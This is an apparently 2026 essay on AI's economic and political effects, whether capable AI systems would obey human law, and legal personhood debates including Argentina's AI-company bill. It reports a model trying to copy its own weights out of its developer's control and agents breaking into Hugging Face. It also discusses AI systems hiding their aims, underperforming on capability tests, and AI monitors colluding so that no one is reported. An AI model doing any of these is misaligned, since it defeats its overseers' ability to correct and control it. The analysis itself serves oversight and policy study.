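That makes the current labour market hard to interpret. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among American workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. They did find signs that employers were hiring fewer young people for those jobs. The rate at which workers aged 22 to 25 moved into them had fallen by about 14%, though this result was barely statistically significant. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson,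 Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported a similar pattern in payroll data. For the same age group, employment in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom may explain part of this.

The figures do not show that AI has put large numbers of people out of work, but they don't rule it out for the future, because a labour market on the rising part of Kulveit's curve would look healthy. They also miss many effects of competition. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI agents working alone. An illustrator who loses a contract to a colleague with an image generator may not appear in any count of jobs lost to AI. If the winning teams follow the AI's suggestions more than their own judgement, important work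 could drift away from what people value while people still hold the jobs.

### Would property, votes and taxes protect people without wages?

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own shares and vote, so a collapse in wages need not leave them powerless. Kulveit and colleagues put the share of American income that goes to labour at about 60%, where it has stayed for over a century. If AI made the economy 20 times as large, and the people who used to live on that 60% now received only 6% of income, through shares, pensions and benefits, their income would double, from 0.6 to 1.2 times the size of the original economy. But their share of spending would fall to a tenth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever while the economy serves other purposes. Under absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to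 meet basic needs, for instance because AI businesses had outbid them for land.

Many people own few shares or none, so they would depend on the state to tax AI profits and pass on the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government living off AI profits, like one living off oil, would have less need to listen to its citizens. States have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that need helped people win schooling and political rights. Such a government could also replace police officers and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders, with AI systems that follow them. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI systems to draft and explain laws.

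The comparison with oil does not prove that democracy would fail, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, courts and army, and AI could remove that need as well as the need for their taxes.

Culture is the third area in which Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what people read, a harmful idea could survive even if it ruined its believers. People might also come to rely on AI companions, which are always patient, for news and advice about the changes they would need to judge. This argument is more speculative than the one about wages, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it.

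Kulveit and colleagues think people would find this hard to resist, because companies and states that hold back lose ground to those that don't. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their scenario has plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, even though people interpret what is happening to them and organise. He expects the prospect of powerful AI to provoke serious social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives, and he thinks this conflict could halt or reverse a trend that looks steady in theory.

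His view has some historical support, since industrial workers won shorter hours through strikes and legislation. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. People can therefore resist most effectively early on, while they still do most of the work, but at that stage wages may be rising and the danger may be hard to see. A country that acted early would also be at a disadvantage if its rivals carried on.

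That problem is most severe for armies, because a slower army may lose a war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. A country could want this without trusting its adversaries' generals, as long as it feared fully autonomous weapons more. Each side would still have to check what software the other was running, which is much harder than counting missiles.

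Ownership, benefits and votes are legal claims, worth only what the law can enforce. Even people with secure property may lose power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Insecure property would be worth much less, and people who contributed little to the economy might be too weak to defend it.

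*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers two reasons to hope that people would keep their property. The first is that growth would make supporting people take such a small share of resources that nobody would bother to dispossess them. But people need land, food and energy, and a system with insatiable goals would always have another use for these, though the paper grants that AI systems may not have such goals. The second is that institutions would protect people whatever the systems wanted. Institutions can protect a weak party by ensuring that a strong one would suffer losses in a conflict, but only while those losses are large relative to what the strong party can produce. After people had lost their leverage, a law binding AI systems would still need an enforcer, and people's property would depend on what that enforcer wanted. If AI systems enforced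 the law, people's property would depend on whether those systems respected property at all.

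## Would AI systems stronger than people have reason to obey human law?

In section III of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagines rational creatures who live among us but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us, however badly we provoked them. He thinks the "laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they would have no secure property: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." If we put AI systems in our place and ourselves in the creatures' place, the passage describes what we could expect from AI systems that had no use for us and nothing to fear from us.

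Hume reached this conclusion because he thought people keep the rules of justice for their usefulness. He notes that after a shipwreck, nobody blames survivors for seizing whatever might save them, whoever owned it. Rules that no longer benefited the stronger side would lapse in the same way. Hume wrote that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves in this position towards the peoples they called Indians, and had stopped treating them humanely as well as justly. Men everywhere were strong enough, when united, to deny women property, yet women commonly gained a share of men's rights by winning over individual men. So kindness may fail along with justice, and a weaker side does better when the stronger side is divided.

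Strong people often obey laws that protect the weak. A baby can own a house, and the adults who could easily take it mostly leave it alone. Some fear punishment, and some could not sell the house because the land registry would block the sale. Others benefit from living where people's houses are safe, and many think it wrong to rob a baby. An AI system might have any of these four reasons to obey, but each works differently for something that can copy itself and that people may find hard to stop.

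### Punishment and locks

Prison deters people because they each have one body and a limited life. If a court orders the deletion of one copy of an AI system and a thousand others keep running, the system may lose very little. A fine deters only someone who owns something. In *Against Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya argues that threatening to modify or destroy an AI system can work only if the system values its own continuation and its makers keep a permanent advantage over it in information and force.

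Sekatskaya thinks today's models already meet the first condition. She cites a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model. In one setting, the model tried to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company's control between 35% and 80% of the time when it had information about a new training objective that conflicted with its values, and 0.5% of the time when it didn't. This is weak evidence for a general drive to survive, since the researchers had supplied both the threat and the opportunity, and the model's written reasoning was about keeping its values. But the experiment does expose a problem with threats, because a system that expects its makers to retrain it if it shows the wrong aims has a reason to hide those aims.

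The law can also threaten the people who own and run AI systems, which is mainly how it works at present. A company facing a large fine for what its agents do has good reason to restrain them, but the threat helps only if the company can do so.

Locks, access limits and off switches have an advantage over threats because they work whatever the system values. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, treats systems that people can reliably control as a separate class. If OpenAI's GPT-4 misbehaves, for example, its operators can turn it off instantly. This protection weakens once copies of a system run on computers that nobody has found, and the break-ins of 2026 offer evidence on how easily agents could reach that point.

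People could also stop AI systems by withholding chips and electricity, but only those who control the supply have this power. In the bargaining model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, if several groups can supply the same input, an AI system can play them off against each other until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. A single government or a cartel of chipmakers could hold out much longer, but everyone else would then depend on how that government or cartel chose to treat them.

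### Would a law among AI systems include people?

If people could neither punish AI systems nor stop them, the systems might still obey the law because it served their interests. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson asked his students what sort of robots they would want in the future, and most wanted weak ones that would stay below them in status. At a workshop that month, experts on advanced AI mostly wanted robots with the right values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson argued that both groups had missed what matters most, which is that robots obey the law.

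Hanson compares people in a world of far more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell. They want low prices, company they like and, above all, safety from robbery, and they care much less about the values locals report in surveys. People could likewise live comfortably on what they owned if robots respected their property. For this to work, Hanson says, the robots should keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves. A robot that robbed a person would then be attacking rules that protected its own property.

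*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* argues, in reply to Hanson, that an AI system that wanted people to get what they value would in principle be far better for them than one with different values that traded with them. Hanson's case is therefore strongest as a fallback for people who doubt that anyone can instil the right values. The comparison with retirement also leaves out some of the protections retirees have. In most rich countries they have votes, children, and the sympathy of workers who expect to grow old themselves, whereas AI systems do not expect to become human.

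Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue against Hanson's sort of condition in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*. They think it is hard to say whether there will be many rival AI systems, because one might dominate the rest through an early breakthrough, or several might jointly build a successor to represent all their goals. Even if many systems shared a common law, they could leave people out of it. You would not call a farmer a thief and refuse to do business with him because he takes eggs from his hens, and AI systems might view robbing humans the same way.

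Yudkowsky and Soares add a technical reason why AI systems might cooperate with each other and leave people out. Two AI systems might be able to inspect each other's workings for any intent to cheat, or together oversee the building of a third system that both trust. People could not join such arrangements because they could not tell an honest design from a fraudulent one. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions by running across a board with options written on it. Nobody can say when the humans there would take over, but few would expect the mice to keep control for long.

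Their reply defeats the idea that AI systems with laws of their own would automatically protect people, and history supports it, since many societies have enforced property rights among themselves while seizing land from outsiders. But it doesn't show that AI systems would go to the trouble of separating human claims from their own. Hens never had contracts or courts, whereas AI systems would start out in an economy where human and AI interests were mixed. Suppose a pension fund owned 60% of a power company and AI systems owned the rest. Taking the fund's shares would mean deciding which other claims were also void, and some AI systems might lose property as a result. This could protect people for a long time if ownership stayed mixed, but a few large AI systems could end the protection at once by agreeing on whose claims to honor.

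### Could contracts keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein ask which legal changes would put peace in the interest of both people and AI systems, rather than relying on AI systems to inherit human law and keep it out of convenience. Their answer applies to systems roughly as capable as people, which have some chance of defeating humanity but would take a real risk by trying. They assume such systems will have goals that conflict with people's.

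Today the law treats an AI system as its owner's property. The owner may retrain or delete it at will, and has good reason to do so if, say, the system's goals overlap with the owner's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%. The system has reason to resist, and since police and governments would back the owner, it has reason to disempower people generally. Salib and Goldstein give each side a choice. It can attack, which for people includes shutting the system down or retraining it, or it can ignore the other side and pursue its own goals. The AI system's payoff comes first in each cell:

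| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI system gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for it in both cases, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI system with extra penalties does not help, because it already expects people to destroy it.

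A legal right not to be deleted helps only when the payoffs happen to allow a deal. Suppose people promise to exploit the system without destroying it, and the promise gives the system 1,500 of the 5,000 they would gain from an unopposed attack. The system then gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 the deal must leave them. But if an unopposed attack were worth only 3,999, no such deal would be possible, because handing over 1,000 would leave people with 2,999. The system can also expect people to break a promise if keeping it leaves them with less.

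A contract not to fight would not work either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case. But the two sides could sign ordinary contracts. An AI system might design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each exchange under an enforceable contract gives each side a payoff of 3, and the two sides can keep trading. After 1,667 rounds each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking at the start.

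For trade with people to work, AI systems would need three rights that companies already have. Without the right to make contracts, the other party could refuse to pay. Without property rights, an owner could confiscate the payment. Without the right to sue for harm, people could threaten a system with damage until it accepted any terms. Salib and Goldstein think some other rights would make people less safe, including unrestricted rights to self-improvement and reproduction. Trade would also give AI systems something to lose, so courts could deter them to some extent by threatening fines or bans from certain business.

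Salib and Goldstein leave discounting, or counting later gains for less than earlier ones, out of this argument and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only for small discounts. If each round counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of threes adds up to 3/0.001, or 3,000, and never reaches 5,000. Trade wins only if the discount is below 0.06% a round. With one round a day, that allows for a discount of about 20% a year, which is generous. With one round a year, almost any impatience, or any doubt that the partner will still be there, would make trade lose.

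Even with trade, panic remains a danger. If each side expects the other to trade, both do best by trading, but a side that expects an attack does best by attacking. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights would signal peaceful intentions, and they cite evidence that commerce reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded for centuries have had less conflict between them in modern times. In an experiment, Israelis randomly given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. The people in these studies could hurt one another, but in Hume's example only one side can hurt the other.

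### What happens as the advantage grows?

What an AI system has already earned from trade does not restrain it. At any moment it has to compare the trade still to come with what it could gain by force. The following sum is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from Salib and Goldstein. Let *T* be the value to the AI system of all its future trade with people, *G* the value of taking everything, *p* its chance of winning a conflict, and *C* what the conflict would cost it. Peace pays when

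T > pG − C

Suppose trading with people is worth *T* = 40 to an AI system, winning an attack on them gains it *G* = 100, and attacking uses up *C* = 10 whether or not it wins. With a 40% chance of winning, an attack is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30, so the system does better by trading. With a 90% chance, an attack is worth 80, twice as much as trading. Attacking is worth more than trading whenever the chance of winning is above 50%.

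A stronger system would probably have a better chance of winning, and it might also lose less in the fight and need less from people. If *C* fell to 2 and *T* to 10, fighting would become the better choice above a 12% chance of winning. The argument from trade therefore weakens as the AI system's advantage grows, possibly for all three reasons at once.

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would not restrain an extremely powerful system, but they think its advantage over people would have to be enormous. To attack without losing much, a system would need weapons that killed people without damaging anything it wanted, and that killed them before they could wreck the chips and power stations. For *T*, they rely on comparative advantage, as Noah Smith does. However clever it becomes, an AI system that wants only to discover prime numbers may hire people to look after its servers, as long as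 chips are the limit on its work. They concede that if energy is the limit, it will want the energy that keeps people alive. How long trade protects people would then depend partly on which resource ran short.

Even an AI system with a 90% chance of winning a war against people could do better by making a deal. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies a standard model in which two sides divide a pot and war destroys part of it. If war destroys 20% of the pot and each side has an even chance of winning, each expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that. If the AI system's chance is 90%, it expects 72% from fighting and people expect 8%, so both sides do better than war under any deal that gives people between 8% and 28%. Such a peace could be orderly and even legal, but its terms would be unlikely to match today's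 law, because a strong system would have reason to demand new terms and people would have reason to accept them.

### Repeated dealings, rival systems and doubt

Repeated dealings strengthen the case for peace, because a party that cheats may lose future partners. This incentive works best when nobody can foresee the last deal. If both sides could foresee a date after which the AI system would no longer need people, they would have to consider what would happen afterward. Goldstein points out that a declining power has a reason to attack while it still can, and that a rising power may anticipate this and attack first.

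People might halt AI development instead of going to war. In the mutualism model, they may do so even when continuing on fair terms would leave both sides better off, because they cannot trust the stronger system to keep those terms. A binding promise would solve this, but it would have to bind a system that might later outthink whoever enforced it. The best time to negotiate it is while people can still halt development.

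Rival AI systems might enforce the law against one another, as Hanson's condition requires. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* gives a formula for when this works. Law-abiding systems leave people a share *x* of their resources, while selfish ones keep everything and can therefore grow faster. Monitors catch a selfish system with probability *q* and take a fraction *s* of its resources. The selfish systems fail to spread only if *s* × *q* is greater than *x*. If law-abiding systems leave people 20%, and monitors catch half of the selfish ones and take 80% of their resources, the expected penalty is 40%. That is more than the 20% the selfish systems gain by keeping everything, so they don't spread.

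If the monitors are AI systems too, and selfish monitors report nobody, the rate of detection falls as selfish systems spread. There is then a tipping point at a selfish share of

1 − x / (s × q₀)

where *q₀* is the detection rate when every monitor is honest. In the example this is 50%. If honest monitors caught only 30% of cheats, it would be about 17%, and beyond that point the selfish systems would take over. This is a reason to keep some monitors that are not AI systems.

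Salib and Goldstein note that millions of AI copies with identical goals, if they could coordinate, would be best described as a single decision-maker. A thousand copies of one model might therefore do little to police one another. People would gain more from several differently trained systems with conflicting interests, for the same reason that the women in Hume's example gained from disagreements among men.

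Doubt about winning might also keep an AI system law-abiding, but *p* already includes that doubt, so it is an extra reason to obey only if the system is especially averse to losing. A doubtful system may also obey only while it waits for better odds, which would look the same from outside as loyalty.

Uncertainty about who would win can even cause a war if the two sides estimate the odds differently. Suppose, in Goldstein's model, that war would destroy 20% of the pot, that the AI system puts its chance of winning at 80%, and that people put their own chance at 60%. The system expects 64% of the pot from fighting and people expect 48%. These add up to 112%, so no division of the pot can give both sides what they expect. Such disagreement is likely, because there has never been a war between people and AI, and scores on capability tests do not translate into odds of victory. People may also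 have trouble getting accurate scores. In the mutualism model, even a well-meaning capable system has a reason to underperform in tests if people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable.

### Making the law part of the system

Fear of punishment, security measures and the benefits of trade all depend in some way on the balance of power. But someone who has accepted a rule as their own keeps it even when nobody is watching and they would gain by breaking it. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose building this kind of commitment to the law into AI agents. They argue that companies should design agents to refuse users' illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. A corrupt official could then not use AI agents to commit crimes.

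*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of using law in the design of AI systems. Developers can train systems to comply with the content of laws, for instance by refusing to make fraudulent claims when selling a product. They can adapt the methods judges use to apply old rules to new cases, so that a system can interpret vague instructions sensibly. They can also borrow legal structures, such as the duties an employee owes an employer, to make systems more trustworthy. None of this requires the law to recognise an AI system as a person, because an agent can behave as if the rules for humans applied to it. California and New York already use a similar idea in their laws on advanced AI, which refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

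Part of the case for using law to guide AI systems is its legitimacy. Companies now write the principles that guide their models, often with little public input, whereas voters in a democracy can influence the laws. Kolt and colleagues call compliance with law a "lower bound", a minimum that other safety work can add to.

Before an AI system can obey the law, someone has to decide which law it should follow. Suppose a user in Berlin asks an agent built in California and running on servers in Ireland to publish a joke about the king of Thailand. Insulting the king is a crime in Thailand. Kolt and colleagues suggest that the relevant law could be that of the place where the system operates, where its developer, deployer or user is, or where its actions affect people. These laws can conflict. Many laws also depend on a person's state of mind. Fraud, for example, usually requires an intention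 to deceive, and nobody has settled what that means for a language model.

Laws can also be unjust. An agent that strictly obeyed American federal law in 1850 would have helped to return people who had escaped from slavery. *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI* proposes teaching human values to AI systems through law, and its discussion includes objections of this kind. One critic there raises the more basic objection that an advanced system, even after thorough legal training, may fully understand what the law requires and not care.

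How much a system would have to care about people to obey their laws depends on whether it weighs the law against its other aims. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* calculates how much weight a system must give people's welfare when it also has a goal of its own. If the system loses as much by leaving people what they need as they gain, measured in comparable units, it must give their welfare at least half the total weight. If it loses 99 times as much, it must give their welfare at least 99%. As a system gets better at using resources for its goal, ordinary good will stops being enough, unless that goal can be fully satisfied. The problem does not arise if the system follows a rule no matter how much it would gain by breaking it.

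Nobody knows how to guarantee that training will produce such a rule. Training adjusts a model's tendencies, and Sekatskaya points out that a model has to interpret its safety instructions, whereas a lift is safe because of how engineers built it. Even agents that complied 99.99% of the time would break the law about a hundred times a day if they took a million actions daily. Most of those violations might be trivial, but a system looking for a way around a rule would not choose its violations at random.

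Even AI systems that obeyed every law could leave people less protected, because the law can change. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects advanced agents to use the law as well as obey it, by signing contracts and going to court, and to help write, interpret and enforce it. Legislators wrote today's laws for people, who tire and run out of money. An agent that filed ten thousand well-argued lawsuits in a morning might overwhelm a court without breaking any rule. If agents also drafted amendments, advised legislators and decided appeals, they could help reshape the laws that bind them, and could then obey those laws while people lost more and more of their protection.

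## Does it matter whether the law treats AI systems as persons?

At present an AI agent can sign a contract or bring a lawsuit only on someone else's behalf. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) found in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that AI systems count as objects, like cars and dogs, everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. When an object causes harm, courts look for a person responsible, such as the manufacturer of a car with bad brakes or the owner of a dog that bites.

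There are two kinds of legal person, and people who argue about AI often confuse them. Human beings are natural persons, whose basic rights rest on what they are. Companies are fictional persons. Lawmakers created them so that a group of people could own things and answer for debts together, and a court can dissolve them. An AI system's status would settle several practical matters:

| | Object, as today | Object that runs a company | Natural person |
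|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns what the system earns | The system's owner | The company | The system |
| Who pays if it does harm | Its maker, owner or user | The company, usually only up to its assets | The system, if it owns anything |
| Who can end it | Its owner | Whoever owns the software; a court can also dissolve the company | Perhaps nobody, without a strong legal reason |

### Argentina's "non-human corporation"

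On 4 June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, published an article in the Financial Times inviting AI businesses to his country. Federico Sturzenegger, his minister of deregulation, contributed to it. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that the article proposed unregulated AI, competitive taxes and a new legal category, the "non-human corporation". AI agents or robots would run such a corporation, which could have human shareholders but would not need any. In La Nación's *Cómo podría cambiar el trabajo en la Argentina* (2026), Sturzenegger's ministry explained that an agent cannot take real risks without a structure that has its own assets and limited liability. Limited liability means that if a company fails, its owners lose only what they put in.

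The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper four days later. He wrote that personhood would give AI agents "a master key" to financial, economic and political systems, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026). AI companies could own property, hire people, sue them and give money to politicians, according to Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood*. Harari expected them to become experts in legal loopholes. He also argued that nobody could be held to account, because the prospect of jail that restrains human executives would not apply to an AI system, according to Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*. A country that granted personhood might become an "AI-state", with non-human corporations governing its inhabitants.

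Milei gave his full answer on 18 June in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026). He argued that if AI-run firms are riskier than others, the case for making them legal persons is stronger, because victims can claim a legal person's assets. A court could also dissolve such a company, seize its property or hold it liable. He added that people exploit loopholes too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the Enron fraud. He also thought Harari was inconsistent to say that AI systems cannot be punished while expecting them to dread bankruptcy as a kind of death. If they do dread it, Milei wrote, they will probably be more careful than human managers.

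A company's assets can compensate victims, but only up to their value. Suppose an AI-run company owns $100,000 and considers a job that pays $50,000, with a 5% chance of causing $10 million of damage. The company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected gain is 0.95 × $50,000 − 0.05 × $100,000, or $42,500. Counting the victims' full losses, the job has an expected loss of $452,500. If the company cares only about its own balance sheet, it should take the job, even under threat of dissolution. Compulsory insurance would deter it, because cover for the damage would cost at least $500,000.

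Human-run companies face the same temptation, but their directors also risk prison, disgrace and a ban from running another company. An agent whose company a court dissolved could register a new one the same day. The law professor Yonathan Arbel suggested that the Argentine bill give AI agents a digital identity for their dealings with people and companies, which would make it more practical to ban repeat offenders. As for Harari's inconsistency, fear of bankruptcy encourages good behaviour only while obeying the law is the safer way to stay solvent, so an agent whose company is about to fail anyway has a strong reason to cheat.

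Harari had ended with the example of the Dutch East India Company, a business that conquered and ruled territory. Milei objected that the Dutch state had given the company the power to make war and sign treaties, which no AI company would have. That is a fair reply about armies, but it does not address political donations, through which a company can influence a government without holding any of its powers.

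### What happened to the bill?

The bill that reached the Argentine Senate in late May was more modest than the article. Corporate lawyers quoted in CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* said that an "automated company" would need a human administrator to oversee it and would be liable for damage its AI caused. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, adds that the person who set up the company, its promoter, had to be human and have unlimited liability. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that the program would not become a person, because the company would hold the rights, duties and assets. It also reports that computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires read the text as allowing boards made up entirely of AI agents. If they are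 right, agents could have made the decisions while a human signed the papers.

Critics considered the bill's safeguards weak. The bill drew on an academic proposal by Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite company Satellogic. Pessarini, in *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, reports that Kargieman's proposal included supervisory bodies, insurance, an off-switch and a human committee that shared liability, and that the bill specified none of them. The lawyer Pablo Serdán told her that even a registered human would be hard to hold responsible, since a court would have to find fault or malice in decisions an algorithm had made.

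On 20 August El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that the government had given up on the idea of a company with no human involvement. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, promised a "responsible person" for every automated company. By El Día's account this could be a human or a legal person, so one company could be responsible for another. On 29 September Infobae's *El oficialismo hace cuentas en el Senado para destrabar el último lote* (2026) described the change as making humans ultimately responsible, and reported that the bill was on standby. The ordinary session of Congress ended on 30 November, and El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026) explains that in December Congress may deal only with 11 topics chosen by the government. La Nación's *El Gobierno confirmó el temario de sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso* (2026) lists these topics,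 which range from the budget to illegal gambling and do not include companies. Unless the government adds the bill, Congress cannot return to it before 2027.

### Is legal status beside the point?

Someone who expects AI systems to dominate people whatever the law says can dismiss this debate. A legal status amounts to a prediction about what courts and police will do. If a system could defeat the police, neither granting nor refusing it rights would change what it could do. On this view, the dispute between Harari and Milei would not affect the outcome.

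The argument applies only if its condition holds, so it doesn't cover a system that the police could still defeat, or one that might win but could easily lose. Those cases need separate answers, especially since AI systems would have to pass through them before reaching the stronger position the argument assumes.

### While AI systems are weaker than the state

Governments are still much stronger than any AI system. A court can fine an AI company, order it to stop or seize its servers, and the company's models cannot prevent it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had permanently deactivated the model responsible. OpenAI did not need a judge's permission, because the model was its property.

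Legal status decides who is responsible for what an AI system does, and the law on break-ins already has a gap. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. If a criminal tells an agent to break into a bank, the criminal intends the break-in and uses the agent as a tool. If engineers give an agent a harmless task and the agent breaks into a bank to finish it, there may be nobody who intended the break-in. An opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, points out that prosecutors cannot charge software, and it calls for a federal court to test whether they can charge the company. Prosecutors would probably have to argue that managers who knew their agents were likely to break in, and ran them anyway, intended the break-in.

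Civil cases are easier to bring because the victim seeks money and does not have to prove a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows some victims to sue. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, goes further. When someone sues a person or company that developed, modified or used an AI system, the law bars the defence that the system acted autonomously. If an agent wipes a hospital's records, for example, its developer can no longer argue that the agent did it by itself. The developer can still argue that something else caused the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the hospital shared the blame by keeping no backups. The second argument should become harder to make as more break-ins are reported.

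AB 316 works because the law treats an AI system as an object. If the agent were a legal person, or worked for a company of its own, its maker could blame the agent or that company for the harm. Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, sees this as the main danger of personhood in *From Slaves to Synths?*. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The maker of a self-driving car could then tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which has no assets. Chesterman would rather make companies keep traceable records, supervise their systems strictly and set money aside for harm.

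Courts can seize a machine without making it a person. Alexander and colleagues explain that cases like the Supreme Court's *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) let a court decide who gets property within its reach when the owner is absent or unknown. The court does not hold the property responsible for anything. Courts could deal in a similar way with servers running an agent that nobody admits to owning. This weakens Milei's claim that AI must have legal personhood to be subject to the law, though a company with its own assets is still convenient to sue.

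Members of Congress have also proposed rules for developers that apply before any harm occurs. After the Hugging Face break-in, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the 15-page bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut a model down, or cut off its customers, on request or in a crisis. The maximum fine was about $20 million a day. Mowshowitz thinks a company might willingly pay that, about $7.3 billion a year, rather than withdraw its main product, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on court orders. As introduced, the bill also based coverage on a model's past revenue, so no new model would have been covered on its first day. It also could not reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their makers cannot shut down copies that other people have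 downloaded.

A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would turn state rules on safety plans and incident reports into federal ones and create an emergency power to shut models down. It would also permanently stop states from enforcing their own rules. Mowshowitz reads the bill as meaning that if the federal official in charge chose not to act, nobody else could.

### When neither side could be sure of winning

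If AI systems grew strong enough to have a real but uncertain chance of defeating a government, their legal status would affect whether they tried. Salib and Goldstein's model applies to this situation. In it, the rights to own property, make contracts and sue make trade more rewarding than war.

However, the same rights are Harari's master key. An AI system that earned a fortune under them would have more to lose in a war, but also more money to spend on winning it. Personhood is a bundle of rights, so lawmakers could try to separate these effects by letting AI-run companies own property and make contracts but forbidding them to donate to politicians or buy weapons. Those limits might be hard to keep. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit Congress had set, which gave American companies the right to spend unlimited money on independent political campaigning.

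Giving AI systems rights could also make them harder to switch off. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, name four people who have recently raised this worry: Harari, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark. If an AI system had a right to go on existing, the people responsible for safety might have to justify switching it off, perhaps in court, when speed mattered most. The worry applies much more to natural personhood than to the Argentine kind. Dissolving a company does not delete the software that ran it, and deleting the software would violate none of the company's rights except possibly its property rights.

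Alexander and Simon assume, for the sake of argument, the hardest case for their view, in which an AI system counts as a natural person with a right to existence that the state may not suspend even in an emergency. They ask how American law would weigh that right against people's right to protection from catastrophe. Their answer depends on the difference between an off-switch, which stops the system but stores its weights and current state so that it could later resume, and a kill-switch, which deletes it. They conclude that the law would allow the off-switch in almost every situation where safety was at stake, as long as someone reviewed the suspension periodically or continually. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

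American courts already let governments do something comparable to people when they are considered dangerous. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let judges jail dangerous defendants before trial. Those defendants lost months of their lives, whereas a stored AI system would lose only the time it spent switched off. The need for a hearing doesn't always cause delay either, since the same court held in 1908 that a city could destroy spoiled food at once and let the owner sue afterwards.

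Denying AI systems rights doesn't guarantee a quick shutdown, because the company that owns a profitable system has rights and good lawyers, and can already contest a shutdown order. Alexander and Simon add that a system that expected fair treatment might cooperate. They would rather file legal papers against a cooperative system than fight one that resists because it expects deletion. They do not want rights for today's models, and they offer their plan as a fallback in case a ban on building such systems fails.

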